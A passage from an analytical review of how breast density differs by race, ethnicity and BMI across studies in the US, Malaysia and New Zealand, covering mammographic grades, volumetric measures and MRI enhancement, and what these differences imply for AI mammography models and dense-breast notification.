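Adjusting for age and menopause changed little, but also adjusting for BMI raised the share of Black women with dense breasts from well below that of White women to above it. The paper's ratios for dense and non-dense breasts together imply that about 46% of women overall had dense breasts. The fully adjusted shares would then be about 55% for Asian women, 50% for Black women, 46% for Hispanic women and 44% for White women. By this estimate, adjustment cuts the gap between Asian and White women by about half and moves Black women from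 8.5 points below White women to 5 or 6 points above them.

Hispanic and White women had nearly the same unadjusted prevalence of dense breasts because differences in age and weight offset each other. The Hispanic women were younger, which goes with denser breasts, but also heavier, which goes with less dense ones. Results from a clinic network in California fit this explanation. Park, Ziogas and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Longitudinal Changes in Mammographic Density in a Multiethnic Breast*, studied only women past menopause, which removes much of the age difference. They found dense breasts in 36.7% of Hispanic, 49.4% of White and 61.6% of Asian women.

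### Why the order of Black and White women reverses

The St. Louis data show the reversal more directly, because Moore and colleagues published the grades separately for three BMI bands. The paper's text gives the middle band's upper limit as 35, but its table gives 30, which better fits the number of women in each band.

| BMI | Share of White women | Share of African American women | Extremely dense, White | Extremely dense, African American | Dense, White | Dense, African American |
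|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25 | 37.3% | 15.3% | 11.4% | 11.8% | 59.2% | 52.1% |
| 25 to 30 | 29.6% | 27.8% | 2.1% | 2.8% | 33.6% | 32.7% |
| Above 30 | 33.0% | 56.9% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 14.9% | 13.9% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 5.0% | 2.9% | 36.9% | 24.9% |

Within every BMI band, extremely dense breasts were slightly more common among the African American women than among the White women. In the whole sample, they were much less common among the African American women, because a far smaller share of these women were in the lowest band, where most extremely dense breasts occur. If the African American women had the same BMI distribution as the White women but kept their own rates within each band, 5.4% of them would have had extremely dense breasts, compared with 5.0% of the White women.

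For dense breasts as a whole, the same calculation raises the African American share from 24.9% to 33.7%, which is still about 3 points below the White share, so the order does not reverse. Wide bands adjust only crudely for BMI, since African American women in the top band may be heavier on average than White women in it. But Moore and colleagues found no reversal either when they merged C with D and put all their factors into a regression, which showed no association between race and density.

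The difference appeared only when the four density categories were kept separate. African American women had higher adjusted odds of extremely dense breasts (odds ratio 1.31, 95% confidence interval 1.13 to 1.52) but lower odds of heterogeneously dense breasts (0.91, 0.84 to 0.99). Merging these two categories averages the increase in the small extremely dense group with the decrease in the much larger heterogeneously dense group.

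An adjusted ratio above 1 means that the African American women were more likely to have extremely dense breasts than their other characteristics would predict. In the St. Louis model, each 5-unit rise in BMI multiplied the odds of extremely dense rather than almost entirely fatty breasts by 0.13. The two groups' mean BMIs differed by 4.1 units, so BMI alone would predict an odds ratio of roughly 0.19. The raw odds ratio was about 0.35, so extremely dense breasts were rarer among the African American women, but not as rare as BMI alone would predict.

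The remaining difference appears in different density categories in the two studies. After full adjustment in the BCSC, Black women had a higher prevalence of heterogeneously dense breasts than the overall population (prevalence ratio 1.08), while their prevalence of extremely dense breasts was close to average (1.02, 0.99 to 1.05). Moore and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern in St. Louis. They adjusted for more factors, including childbearing, alcohol and BMI at age 18, and all their patients used the same breast centre. The BCSC model includes neither the facility nor the radiologist. If Black women more often attended clinics whose radiologists assign higher density grades, part of the 1.08 would come from that grading. The narrow confidence interval, 1.08 to 1.09, doesn't account for that kind of error.

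Both studies support the conclusion that BMI explains most or all of the lower density grades among Black women. The small difference that remains is much less certain.

### The racial difference changes with BMI

A single adjusted ratio also leaves out differences between thinner and heavier women. In St. Louis, the adjusted odds ratio for extremely dense breasts was 0.82 for women with a BMI below 25, 1.54 between 25 and 30, and 1.21 above 30. Only the middle estimate has a confidence interval that excludes 1, but the overall interaction between race and BMI was statistically significant (P < 0.001). Among women with a BMI below 25, African American women had clearly lower odds of heterogeneously dense breasts (0.61).

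The BCSC data follow a similar pattern. Among women of normal weight or below, Black and Hispanic women had dense breasts less often than White women in the same BMI category. Among overweight and obese women, they had dense breasts more often. Asian women had the highest prevalence in every category. Kerlikowske and colleagues describe a model with one race effect for all BMIs, so the ratio of 1.08 for Black women averages over BMI. In a thinner population, it could be below 1.

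BMI measures the whole body, and two women with the same BMI can have different amounts of fat in their breasts. This might explain part of the interaction, but neither study can test it. Kerlikowske and colleagues had no measurements of where the women carried fat, and most heights and weights were self-reported.

BMI was still by far the best predictor of density in Moore and colleagues' data, though it was weaker for African American women. It explained 22.2% of the variation among African American women, compared with 26.2% among White women and in the whole sample. BMI at age 18 explained 9.5% overall. All factors together explained 28.6% among African American women and 33.6% among White women. These percentages are generalised R² values, which describe how much the predictors improve the model's fit, so they are only loosely comparable with R² from linear regression. Some of the unexplained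 variation must come from radiologists grading similar breasts differently, which no information about the patient would remove.

### Why earlier studies disagreed

Earlier studies disagreed about whether Black or White women have denser breasts. In *Variation in Mammographic Breast Density by Race*, El-Bastawissi, White and colleagues (2001) compared about 28,500 women in a Seattle health plan. After adjusting for BMI, childbearing and hormone use, they found that Black women up to age 65 had 1.3 to 1.7 times the odds of dense breasts compared with White women. The odds were similar for Black and White women over 65.

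Two years later, del Carmen, Hughes and colleagues (2003), in *Racial differences in mammographic breast density*, concluded that density was lower in African American women. Seven readers graded the mammograms of 769 women from five sites, and the team converted the density categories to numbers from 1 to 4. The mean was 2.43 for African American women, 2.65 for Latina women and 2.69 for White women. A racial effect remained after they adjusted for age, BMI and reader, and they suggested it might be intrinsic.

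Del Carmen then led a study of 15,292 women in Boston, which found that age and BMI accounted for the differences in density in every group except Asian women. According to AuntMinnie's *Breast studies*, only about 560 of the women (3.67%) were African American. With so few, the margin of error for the share with dense breasts is around 4 percentage points even before adjustment. The adjusted difference between Black and White women in the BCSC was only slightly larger, so the Boston study could easily have missed it.

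A study's results also depend on how it groups the density categories. Moore and colleagues cite a Philadelphia study by McCarthy and colleagues (2016) that merged C and D and found no racial difference in grades, although computer measurements of density did differ by race. Moore and colleagues also cite Oppong, Dash and colleagues (2017), *Breast density in multiethnic women presenting for screening mammography*, as finding fewer extremely dense breasts among African American women than among White women, whereas Kerlikowske and colleagues cite the same study as finding higher density among Black women. Both descriptions could be accurate if one refers to category D and the other to density in general, or if only one includes the adjustment for BMI.

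Changes in equipment add another source of disagreement. Tomosynthesis takes X-ray images from several angles and reconstructs the breast in slices, and software can combine these into a synthetic mammogram that replaces the ordinary one. RSNA's *Breast Density Assessment Varies Greatly by Screening Method and Race* (2019) describes an analysis of 24,736 women screened between 2010 and 2017, in which radiologists graded fewer women as dense when they used the newer methods. The paper, *Effect of mammographic screening modality on breast density assessment*, reports an odds ratio of 0.62 for high density when tomosynthesis was paired with a synthetic mammogram instead of a digital one. The change was greater for Black women than for White women. A hospital that switched equipment could therefore record a wider racial gap without any change in its patients' breasts. Kerlikowske and colleagues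 report that earlier BCSC work found similar grades with digital mammography and tomosynthesis, so the effect probably varies in size between clinics.

### Which difference an AI model encounters

The unadjusted distribution of density describes the shift between groups in the images an AI model is given, because those images come from women with their actual BMIs. The adjusted distribution describes a hypothetical population in which all groups have the same BMIs.

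The choice between unadjusted and adjusted figures changes the prediction for Black women. If a model trained mostly on White women misses more cancers in dense breasts, density alone should make it miss a smaller share of cancers in Black women than in White women, because the unadjusted figures show that a smaller share of Black women have dense breasts. The adjusted ratio of 1.08 would lead to the opposite prediction. For Asian women, both figures point to more missed cancers, but the adjusted ratio understates the increase.

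In the unadjusted figures, the shift is also much larger for Asian women than for Black women. About 20 in every 100 White women would have to change density category for the BCSC's distribution for White women to match the one for Asian women. To match the one for Black women, about 9 in 100 would have to change, mostly to less dense categories. The St. Louis distribution gives about 12 in 100, and it can stand in for hospitals that have published AI results but no density grades by race.

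These numbers probably understate how much the images differ, because a BI-RADS category doesn't measure breast size, which tends to increase with BMI. A model could still receive quite different images from two groups with identical grades.

The adjusted difference helps identify the cause and choose a remedy. If BMI accounts for most of the difference in density between Black and White women, developers could cover much of the missing variety by collecting images from women with a wide range of BMIs, whatever their race. The adjusted difference also helps predict what will happen at other hospitals. If a hospital's Black and White patients have similar BMIs, the usual difference in density could disappear or reverse, and a model's results from another hospital might not carry over.

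However, BMI differs between groups partly for social reasons, so adjusting for it removes some of the effects of how women live along with any biological ones.

### What the grades decide for patients

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Mammography Quality Standards Act* (2023), a rule that took effect on 10 September 2024, requires every mammography report to give one of the four density categories. The patient's summary states whether her breast tissue is not dense (category A or B) or dense (C or D). The statement for dense breasts adds that for some people "other imaging tests in addition to a mammogram may help find cancers". State laws can require more, and DenseBreast-info's *FDA National Dense Breast Reporting* lists 39 states and the District of Columbia with their own requirements.

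Only the boundary between B and C affects which federal statement a woman receives. Between 80% and 84% of each BCSC group were in category B or C, so a one-step disagreement between readers, or between a reader and an AI model, will often change the statement. BMI does not affect the federal wording. At BCSC rates, 66 of every 100 Asian women and 37 of every 100 Black women would receive the statement for dense breasts.

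Kerlikowske and colleagues argue that this directs attention to the wrong women. They cite evidence that Black women have higher rates of advanced cancer after mammography, while Asian women have lower rates of interval cancer. *Advanced Versus Invasive Breast Cancer Risk in a Screening Population* reports age-standardised estimates from a BCSC risk model, in which 67.1% of Black women had an intermediate or high six-year risk of advanced breast cancer, compared with 29.2% of White, 23.5% of Hispanic and 14.5% of Asian women. By contrast, dense breasts were most common in Asian women and least common in Black women, with almost equal shares in Hispanic and White women.

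Kerlikowske and colleagues prefer to decide who should discuss extra screening by using a risk estimate that combines density with BMI and race. They also suggest basing notification on dense volume, which previous research found to be lowest in Asian women despite their high BI-RADS grades. They had no computer measurements of density for the BCSC women, so they could not calculate how many in each group would receive a different statement under that change.

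## Computer-measured density in Philadelphia, Malaysia and New Zealand

Unlike the BCSC registries, one hospital in Philadelphia had both a radiologist's grade and computer measurements for the same women. *Racial Differences in Quantitative Measures of Area and Volumetric Breast Density* (McCarthy, Keller and colleagues, 2016) compared 5,282 Black and 4,216 White women screened at the University of Pennsylvania. The groups were almost the same age, but mean BMI was 32.4 among the Black women and 26.4 among the White women, a wider gap than in St. Louis.

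The team took BI-RADS grades from the radiologists' reports and used automated software to measure dense area, dense volume, and percent density by area and by volume. For each computed measure, they classed breasts as dense if the value was above the median. They used logistic regression to compare the odds of dense breasts by race, adjusting for age, BMI, age at first period, menopause, family history, childbearing and hormone use. Because the racial difference varied with BMI, they reported results for obese and non-obese women separately.

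Several of the same researchers had earlier measured breast density in a smaller group at the same hospital. *Associations between breast density and a panel of single nucleotide polymorphisms* (Keller, McCarthy and colleagues, 2015) compared 389 White and 250 Black women with normal or benign mammograms, without adjusting the racial comparison for BMI. The table compares the two studies. The unadjusted values for the larger study come from Healio's *Racial differences in breast density may affect cancer risk assessment, screening* (2016).

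| Measure | Larger study, White | Larger study, Black | Adjusted odds of high density in Black women | Smaller study, White | Smaller study, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense area | Similar | Similar | 40–51% higher | 30.0 cm² | 29.8 cm² |
| Area percent density | 17.1% | 12.3% | 18–26% higher | 20.1% | 14.7% |
| Dense volume | 196.1 cm³ | 266.9 cm³ | 27–55% higher | 137.7 cm³ | 215.2 cm³ |
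| Volume percent density | 11.6% | 9.8% | 32–65% higher | 25.1% | 22.7% |
| BI-RADS grade | – | – | No significant difference | – | – |

Before adjustment, White women had higher percent density and Black women had more dense volume. After adjustment for BMI, age and other characteristics, all four computed measures were higher in Black women, while the radiologists' grades showed no difference. The odds ratios correspond to a 54% to 62% chance of a Black woman being above the median, depending on the measure, if a White woman with the same characteristics has a 50% chance.

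The smaller study found the same order among the groups but different density levels. Although both studies were done at the same hospital, average volume percent density among White women was 25.1% in one and 11.6% in the other, so a cut-off chosen using one study's readings would not work for the other's.

The groups also overlap a great deal. Judging from the averages and spreads in the smaller study, a randomly chosen Black woman would have more dense volume than a randomly chosen White woman about 70% of the time. The White woman would have higher area percent density about 65% of the time and higher volume percent density about 57% of the time. These figures are also the approximate AUCs for guessing whether a woman is Black or White from each measurement alone.

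### How a grade and a measurement can disagree

Two measures of breast density can rank the same women differently. In the smaller study, one program, Quantra, calculated both dense volume and volume percent density from the same images, but the correlation between them was only 0.10. A woman with more FGT than another was therefore only slightly more likely to have a higher percentage.

Radiologists grade density by judging how much of the image looks white, so area percent density is the nearest computed equivalent. It had the smallest adjusted difference in the study by McCarthy and colleagues, with an odds ratio of 1.18 among non-obese women (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.37) and 1.26 among obese women (1.04 to 1.53). The radiologists' grades may therefore differ from area percent density less than the labels "significant" and "not significant" suggest.

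Inconsistent grading could account for much of that disagreement, but the grades aren't just a noisier version of the volume measurements. When a different radiologist reads the next mammogram, 17% of labels switch. If those switches were all random mistakes, each reading would be wrong about 9.5% of the time, and a true odds ratio of 1.18 would shrink to about 1.14, which a study of this size could easily miss. The same mistakes would shrink an odds ratio of 1.65, the highest for volume percent density, only to about 1.50, which the study should have detected.

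The cutoff between dense and non-dense also differs. A cutoff at the median classes half of all women as dense, whereas radiologists at the hospital graded only about 30% of mammograms as dense in a later set of screens from 2015 to 2021. A racial difference near the middle of the range may not appear at higher densities. In St. Louis, Moore and colleagues found racial differences in opposite directions in categories C and D.

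Volume measurements also include depth, which a radiologist can't see directly. In the smaller study, dense area was the same in both groups, but dense volume was 56% higher in Black women. Dividing volume by area gives dense tissue an average thickness of 4.6 cm in White women and 7.2 cm in Black women. The 7.2 cm figure is suspiciously large, since at least three quarters of the women in each ethnic group in New Zealand had compressed breasts thinner than that. Quantra must have counted dense tissue in places that the area program classified as fat. Some of it could be thin layers of FGT that look grey rather than white, and some could be an error that grows with breast size. We can't tell how much each contributes without MRI scans of the same women.

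BMI is another source of uncertainty, because the hospital's records mixed measured and self-reported values. Errors in BMI would leave part of the effect of weight in the adjusted results. Because the Black women were heavier, this would make their percent density look too low and their dense volume too high. The adjusted differences in percent density are therefore more likely to be too small, and the difference in dense volume too large.

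BMI also poorly explains the change in dense area from no difference to 40–51% higher odds. In the LIBRA evaluation by Keller and colleagues, dense area hardly varied with BMI. Childbearing and hormone use, which the Philadelphia model included, may explain more of the change.

The smaller study tested whether 12 genetic variants linked to breast cancer were also linked to density, using four measures in each of two racial groups. Four of the 96 tests gave a P value below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about five. These variants therefore do little to explain why density differs.

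These findings do not settle which method is best. In a study by Brandt and colleagues, described by Health Imaging, Volpara classified 51% of women as having dense breasts, Quantra 37% and radiologists 43%. The radiologists' grades distinguished women with cancer from women without it better than either program did. In an editorial quoted by Healio, Kerlikowske and Vachon argued that radiologists' grades and computer measurements probably provide complementary information.

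### Density, weight and cancer risk

A difference in density matters more if it goes with a difference in cancer risk. *Interplay of BMI and volumetric breast density measures and breast cancer risk* (Mahmoud, Winham and colleagues, 2025) examined this in 526 Black and 3,173 White women from the Mayo Clinic and the University of Pennsylvania. This nested case-control study compared 1,013 women who developed invasive cancer with 2,686 matched women from the same larger group who did not.

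Volpara, like Quantra, measured more dense volume but lower volume percent density in Black women, whose BI-RADS grades were also lower. All three measures were associated with cancer in both groups. Adjusting for BMI strengthened the associations for BI-RADS grades and percent density but did not change the one for dense volume.

Comparisons of breast density and cancer risk need to adjust for BMI because it affects both. *Adjusting for BMI in analyses of volumetric mammographic density* cites correlations between BMI and percent density of −0.41 to −0.61, so heavier women tend to have a lower percent density. After menopause, a higher BMI also raises the risk of breast cancer. An unadjusted comparison therefore understates the effect of density, because women with fatty breasts tend to be heavier and their weight raises their risk. Before menopause, a higher BMI goes with lower risk, so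 an unadjusted comparison exaggerates the effect of density.

This supports Shepherd and colleagues' proposal to use dense volume, which would not require knowing a woman's BMI. An AI risk model that relies on percent density and takes only the mammogram as input would have to infer her body size from the image to make the same correction. However, in the LIBRA evaluation, which measured volume with Quantra, Keller and colleagues found that adjusting for BMI weakened the link between dense volume and cancer. That study had only 106 women with cancer, and the two programs may respond differently to large breasts.

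After adjustment for BMI, the odds ratio for BI-RADS density was 2.06 in Black women (1.45 to 2.91) and 1.55 in White women (1.38 to 1.74), with a P value of 0.04 for the difference. On that evidence, a dense grade would be a stronger warning for a Black woman. Other studies make this doubtful:

- *Mammographic density and breast cancer risk in White and African American women*, with 491 cases and 528 controls from North Carolina, found an association that looked stronger in White women.
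- *Adapting the BOADICEA breast and ovarian cancer risk models* tested BCSC data for an ethnic difference in the effect of density. The P value was 0.12 for women under 50 and 0.053 for older women, so the developers kept the same relative risks for every group.
- *Genome-wide association study of Asian women identifies putative mammographic density-associated loci* cites a global study of 14,000 women with cancer and 226,000 without, in which density predicted risk equally well across populations.

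Weight could also explain the stronger association in Black women. *Combined effect of volumetric breast density and body mass index* (2019) found that the link between volume percent density and cancer grows stronger as BMI rises. If the same is true of BI-RADS grades, a group with a higher average BMI would show a stronger association regardless of race, and a single adjustment for BMI would not remove the difference.

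The choice of measure already affects who gets extra screening. A 2023 Pennsylvania law requires insurers to cover extra screening for women with extremely dense breasts, and for women with heterogeneously dense breasts plus another risk factor, such as a lifetime cancer risk above 20%. In *Racial Differences in Screening Eligibility by Breast Density After State-Level Insurance Expansion*, Mahmoud, Ehsan and colleagues (2025) applied these criteria to 68,478 women screened at the University of Pennsylvania. About 7.7% of the White women and 1.6% of the Black women would have qualified. By the paper's counts, differences in extreme density account for a little over half of that gap, and differences in calculated risk account for the rest.

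The criteria also identified few of the women whose cancers the mammogram had missed. Among women diagnosed with cancer within a year of a clear mammogram, 10 of the 35 White women and none of the 17 Black women would have qualified. Because there were only 17 Black women in this group, the true share who would qualify could be as high as 20%. The team suggests that dense volume might identify such women better, but did not test this.

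### Malay, Indian and Chinese women in Malaysia

The Philadelphia studies compare Black and White women. *Ethnic Differences in Mammographic Densities* (Mariapun, Li and colleagues, 2015) compares Malay, Indian and Chinese women, all of whom an American form would usually record as "Asian". The women attended a subsidised screening programme near Kuala Lumpur. The main comparison covers 138 Malay, 199 Indian and 205 Chinese women. The study randomly sampled the Chinese women from a total of 903, because very unequal groups would have caused problems for the statistical model.

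The team measured density with an automated area method, which it checked against Cumulus readings within each ethnic group.

| Measure | Malay | Indian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean BMI | 27.0 | 27.2 | 23.7 |
| Percent density, unadjusted | 23.5% | 21.5% | 31.7% |
| Percent density, fully adjusted | 24.2% | 24.3% | 28.5% |
| Dense area, unadjusted | 26.9 cm² | 25.9 cm² | 27.0 cm² |
| Non-dense area, unadjusted | 95.0 cm² | 104.5 cm² | 63.6 cm² |

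Percent density in Chinese women was 35% higher than in Malay women (8 percentage points) and 47% higher than in Indian women (10 percentage points). Adjusting for age and BMI reduced the relative differences to about 20%, and also adjusting for menopause and childbearing reduced them to about 18%.

Dense area was practically identical in all three groups, so the difference in percent density comes almost entirely from fat. If the average Chinese woman had the same non-dense area as the average Malay woman, her percent density would drop from about 30% to 22%, the same as the Malay woman's. The groups still differed in non-dense area after adjustment for BMI, which suggests that women of the same BMI carry different amounts of breast fat in different ethnic groups. That would help explain why adjusting for BMI does not remove the difference in percent density.

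Mariapun and colleagues found that, after full adjustment, percent density in Chinese women was 17% to 20% higher than in the other two groups among postmenopausal women, and 17% to 18% higher among the rest. The difference was no smaller after menopause, but it lost statistical significance (P = 0.053) because there were fewer postmenopausal women, including only 42 Malay women. These figures don't really support the paper's conclusion that age, BMI and childbearing explain the ethnic difference after menopause but not before it.

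The paper also suggests that percent density reflects the higher rate of breast cancer among Chinese women in Malaysia. Indian women don't fit that explanation, because their cancer rate, 55.8 per 100,000, is close to the Chinese rate of 59.7 and far above the Malay rate of 33.9, yet their percent density matches that of Malay women. The sample may partly explain this. Malays are 51% of Malaysia's population but were only about a tenth of the women screened, and the Malay women screened were richer and better educated than the Chinese and Indian women. The team thinks these Malay women probably had a lower BMI, and so a higher percent density, than Malay women in general.

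### Māori, Pacific and Asian women in New Zealand

*Age and Ethnic Differences in Volumetric Breast Density in New Zealand Women* reports Volpara density measurements for 4,239 women from one regional screening programme. Pākehā are New Zealanders mainly of British or other European descent. The table gives medians, and its last column uses Volpara's boundary between categories B and C.

| Group | Women | Breast volume | Dense volume | Percent density | Share at 7.5% density or above |
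|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pākehā | 3,091 | 924 cm³ | 49.9 cm³ | 5.6% | 36% |
| Māori | 316 | 984 cm³ | 53.7 cm³ | 5.5% | 34% |
| Pacific | 170 | 1,107 cm³ | 51.3 cm³ | 4.7% | 25% |
| Asian | 662 | 604 cm³ | 45.8 cm³ | 8.1% | 54% |

Asian women had the highest percent density and the lowest dense volume. Their median breast volume was 35% below that of Pākehā women, but their dense volume was only 8% lower. As in Malaysia, their percent density was high mostly because they had less breast fat. More than half of them would count as dense by percentage, while only 16% were in the top fifth of all women by dense volume.

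Māori women had about the same percent density as Pākehā women, but their dense volume was 9% higher. The programme did not record BMI, so the researchers used the volume of non-dense tissue as a stand-in. After they adjusted for this, age and the type of X-ray machine, the difference was 6% (1% to 12%). It was 10% among women over 50 and 2% among younger women, though the confidence intervals overlap.

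The researchers did not adjust percent density for non-dense tissue because the percentage already includes that volume. The 30% excess they report for Asian women is adjusted only for age and machine, so it should be compared with the Malaysian figures before adjustment for BMI, not with the 18%.

Māori women also have the highest rate of breast cancer in New Zealand, and the researchers suggest that density may contribute, but on these numbers it can't contribute much. A 9% difference in dense volume is about a fifth of a standard deviation, judging from the spread among Pākehā women. If each standard deviation raised the risk by half, roughly what Habel and colleagues found for percent density on Hologic machines, Māori women would have about 8% more breast cancer than Pākehā women. The actual excess in 2001–04 was 24%.

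### What a single "Asian" category hides

Chinese women are the largest Asian group in New Zealand, followed by Indian and Korean women. In Britain, "Asian" often means people with origins in the Indian subcontinent, and there the result reverses. In *Correlation of ethnicity with breast density as assessed by Quantra™*, Tzias, George and colleagues (2011) measured breast density in 428 women with breast symptoms at a London hospital. The mean was 21.9% in Asian women, 24.3% in Black women and 24.7% in White women. The comparison is unadjusted and the women were not ordinary screening patients, but an earlier British study cited by the New Zealand researchers also found the lowest density in South Asian women.

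So users of a dataset that records only "Asian" cannot predict even whether density will be higher or lower than in White women. Based on the Malaysian averages, mean percent density would be 29.7% in a dataset whose Asian women were 80% Chinese and 20% Indian, and 23.5% in one with those proportions swapped. A developer who compared the two datasets would see a distribution shift within one racial category.

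The same problem affects tests of AI models. A model might miss more cancers than average in Chinese women and fewer in Indian women, and the two would cancel out in a single figure for Asian women. If nearly all the women tested were Chinese, the figure would be a poor guide to the model's performance at a hospital with mostly Indian patients. Reporting results for each group separately helps only if each group is large enough. If 20 of 200 Asian women with cancer were Indian, an estimated sensitivity of 70% for the Indian women would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

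Datasets could partly avoid this problem by recording BMI, breast volume and measured density along with a more specific ethnic label. Developers could then report errors at each level of density, and a hospital could weight those results by its own mix of patients. This would work only to the extent that density accounts for the differences between images, and every hospital would have to measure density with the same program.

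## Fibroglandular tissue and enhancement on MRI in Philadelphia

At the University of Pennsylvania, mammogram software measured 36% to 56% more dense volume in Black women than in White women, but some of that excess may be an error that grows with breast size. MRI is one way to check. In a November 2025 study in *Cancer*, Mahmoud and colleagues used the networks from Lew and colleagues to measure fibroglandular tissue (FGT) on MRI in 200 Black and 1,002 White women from the same health system. They also measured how much the FGT brightened after an injection of contrast agent, which an ordinary mammogram can't show.

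The women were 40 to 74 years old and had never had breast cancer. Each had a mammogram with negative or benign findings and then an MRI scan between 2016 and 2023.

### Equal amounts of gland in breasts of different size

Mean FGT volume was 202 cm³ in the Black women and 194 cm³ in the White women, but this difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.43). Mean breast volume differed far more, at 3,060 cm³ in the Black women and 2,034 cm³ in the White women. These volumes appear to be totals for both breasts, since half of 202 cm³ is close to the 102 cm³ that Wang and colleagues measured in single breasts at UCSF.

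Dividing mean FGT volume by mean breast volume gives an approximate percent density for each group:

Black women: 202 ÷ 3,060 = 6.6%

White women: 194 ÷ 2,034 = 9.5%

The Black women had slightly more fibroglandular tissue (FGT) but a much lower percent density, because their breasts contained about 55% more fat and other tissue. If their breasts had been the White women's average size, the same amount of FGT would have given them a percent density of 9.9%. Radiologists graded 57% of the Black women and 77% of the White women as dense on mammograms, in line with the difference in percent density rather than in FGT volume.

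A ratio of two means only approximates average percent density, because it gives more weight to women with large breasts. Suppose two women each have 100 cm³ of FGT, in breasts of 1,000 and 4,000 cm³. Their percent densities are 10% and 2.5%, which average 6.25%, but the ratio of the means is 4%. The true averages in Philadelphia are therefore probably higher than 6.6% and 9.5%. Breast volume varied by about the same proportion in both groups, so the approximation should lower both figures by a similar factor and shouldn't change which is higher.

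The paper's means and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of about −13 to 29 cm³ for the difference in FGT. An excess above 15% is therefore unlikely in these women, and the mammogram software measured a much larger one. This strengthens the suspicion that the software reads too high in larger breasts, but doesn't prove it, because the studies measured different women. Doctors also refer some women for MRI because their breasts are dense, which could make the scanned groups more alike in FGT than Black and White women in general.

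### How enhancement is measured

For a contrast-enhanced MRI, staff scan the breasts, inject an agent containing the metal gadolinium into a vein, and scan again. Most breast cancers brighten on the second scan because they have a rich blood supply. Normal fibroglandular tissue (FGT) brightens too, which radiologists call background parenchymal enhancement (BPE). BPE varies greatly between women, tends to fall after menopause, and probably reflects how hormonally active the tissue is.

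Radiologists grade BPE by eye as minimal, mild, moderate or marked. Mahmoud and colleagues also calculated an enhancement ratio (ER) for every voxel of FGT:

ER = (signal after contrast − signal before contrast) ÷ (signal before contrast + ε).

The constant ε only prevents division by zero. A voxel whose signal rises from 100 to 125 has a ratio of 0.25, meaning it became 25% brighter. The team summarised each woman's voxels with two numbers. Median BPE is the middle enhancement ratio across her FGT, and the BPE ratio is the share of her FGT voxels at or above a cutoff of 1.2.

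Under this formula, a cutoff of 1.2 would count only voxels that became at least 120% brighter. The cutoff makes more sense as the signal after contrast divided by the signal before, where 1.2 means 20% brighter. *Association of Breast Cancer Odds with Background Parenchymal Enhancement* (Watt, Thakran and Sung, 2023), which the team cites for the cutoff, used a 20% increase. The results also fit a 20% cutoff. If the average median BPE among White women, 7.76, meant an increase of 776%, more than half of a typical woman's FGT would pass either cutoff, but on average only 22% did. The median BPE values must therefore be percentages.

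Watt and colleagues also linked higher BPE to breast cancer by comparing 536 women who had the disease with 940 who did not. After adjustment for FGT volume and other factors, the odds of cancer were 1.74 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 2.46) among women in the highest third for the share of FGT that enhanced as among those in the lowest third. Only 80 of the 1,476 women were Black, too few to tell whether BPE predicts cancer equally well in Black women.

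BPE readings in the study by Watt and colleagues were about twice as high as those in Philadelphia, so a risk threshold set in one study would not apply to the other. Among women with BPE that radiologists graded as marked, typical median BPE was 37.5% in the Watt study and 19.7% in Philadelphia. Among women with BPE graded as minimal, it was 9.3% and 4.1%, respectively.

### A small difference in enhancement

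Median background parenchymal enhancement (BPE) averaged 9.43% in the Black women and 7.76% in the White women. After Mahmoud and colleagues adjusted for age, BMI, menopausal status and fibroglandular tissue volume, the difference was 1.51 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 2.90). The BPE ratio averaged 25% in the Black women and 22% in the White women, and the adjusted difference of 3 percentage points was borderline significant (P = 0.05).

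A few women had very high BPE, which can raise a group's average. The team therefore repeated the regressions on the logarithms of both measures, to compare women by proportion. Median BPE was then about 25% higher in the Black women (confidence interval 7% to 46%), but the BPE ratio was only 8% higher (5% lower to 23% higher). The two measures correlated at 0.92 in Watt and colleagues' data, so a robust racial difference should normally appear in both. The disagreement suggests that the difference is close to the smallest that a study with 200 Black women can detect.

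The two groups also overlap almost completely in background parenchymal enhancement (BPE) and fibroglandular tissue (FGT). Judging roughly from the means and standard deviations, a randomly chosen Black woman would have higher median BPE than a randomly chosen White woman about 55% of the time, more FGT about 52% of the time, and larger breast volume about 70% of the time. A model trained on MRI features could therefore learn more about race from breast size than from the average amount of FGT or its enhancement.

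The team used causal mediation analysis to find out whether a known risk factor accounts for the difference in BPE. For each factor, they estimated how large the racial gap would be if every woman had the same value. Equalising menopausal status would remove 9% of the gap in median BPE, FGT volume 1%, and age or BMI less than 0.1%.

In the regression, each extra cubic centimetre of FGT went with about 0.006 points more BPE, so the groups' difference of 8 cm³ accounts for only about 0.05 points. But the analysis does not establish that a gap would remain after accounting for FGT. The estimated difference in median BPE was 1.16 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero (−0.24 to 2.57). Childbearing, age at first period and social circumstances could all contribute to a gap, but the team had no data on them.

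The result for BMI is doubtful because the published numbers are inconsistent. The paper gives each factor's effect per unit and per standard deviation, which together imply the factor's standard deviation in the regression. For age and FGT volume, the implied value roughly matches the table of patient characteristics. For BMI, it is about 140 units, while the table gives 7 to 8. A few impossible values, such as a weight entered in the wrong unit, could explain this, and they would have made the adjustment for BMI almost useless.

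The same errors might explain why the Black women's mean BMI in the table is slightly lower than the White women's (29.8 vs. 30.9), although their breasts were 50% larger. If the Black women were in fact heavier, and heavier women have higher BPE, weight could explain part of the 1.51 points.

### The same health system, graded by radiologists

A companion paper in *Radiology* (January 2026) compared radiologists' BPE grades in a larger group from the same four sites over the same years. *Breast MRI shows higher BPE levels in Black women* (Carey) and *Looking Beyond Breast Density* (RSNA) describe its results. The table shows them alongside the grades from the *Cancer* paper. High BPE means a grade of moderate or marked.

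| | *Cancer*, Black | *Cancer*, White | *Radiology*, Black | *Radiology*, White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 200 | 1,002 | 388 | 2,101 |
| Extremely dense breasts | 10% | 20% | 11% | 21% |
| Minimal BPE | 17% | 22% | 16% | 20% |
| Mild BPE | 49% | 49% | 46% | 47% |
| Moderate BPE | 25% | 22% | 27% | 25% |
| Marked BPE | 10% | 7% | 11% | 8% |
| High BPE | 35% | 29% | 38% | 33% |

In the *Radiology* paper, the difference between 38% and 33% was not statistically significant (P = 0.11). After adjustment for breast density, age, menopausal status and BMI, Black women had 1.31 times the odds of high BPE (P = 0.04).

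Adjustment raised the odds ratio only slightly, from about 1.24, calculated from the unadjusted percentages, to 1.31. If 33% of White women have high BPE, an odds ratio of 1.31 means that about 39% of otherwise similar Black women do too. The gap is then about 6 points, compared with 5 before adjustment.

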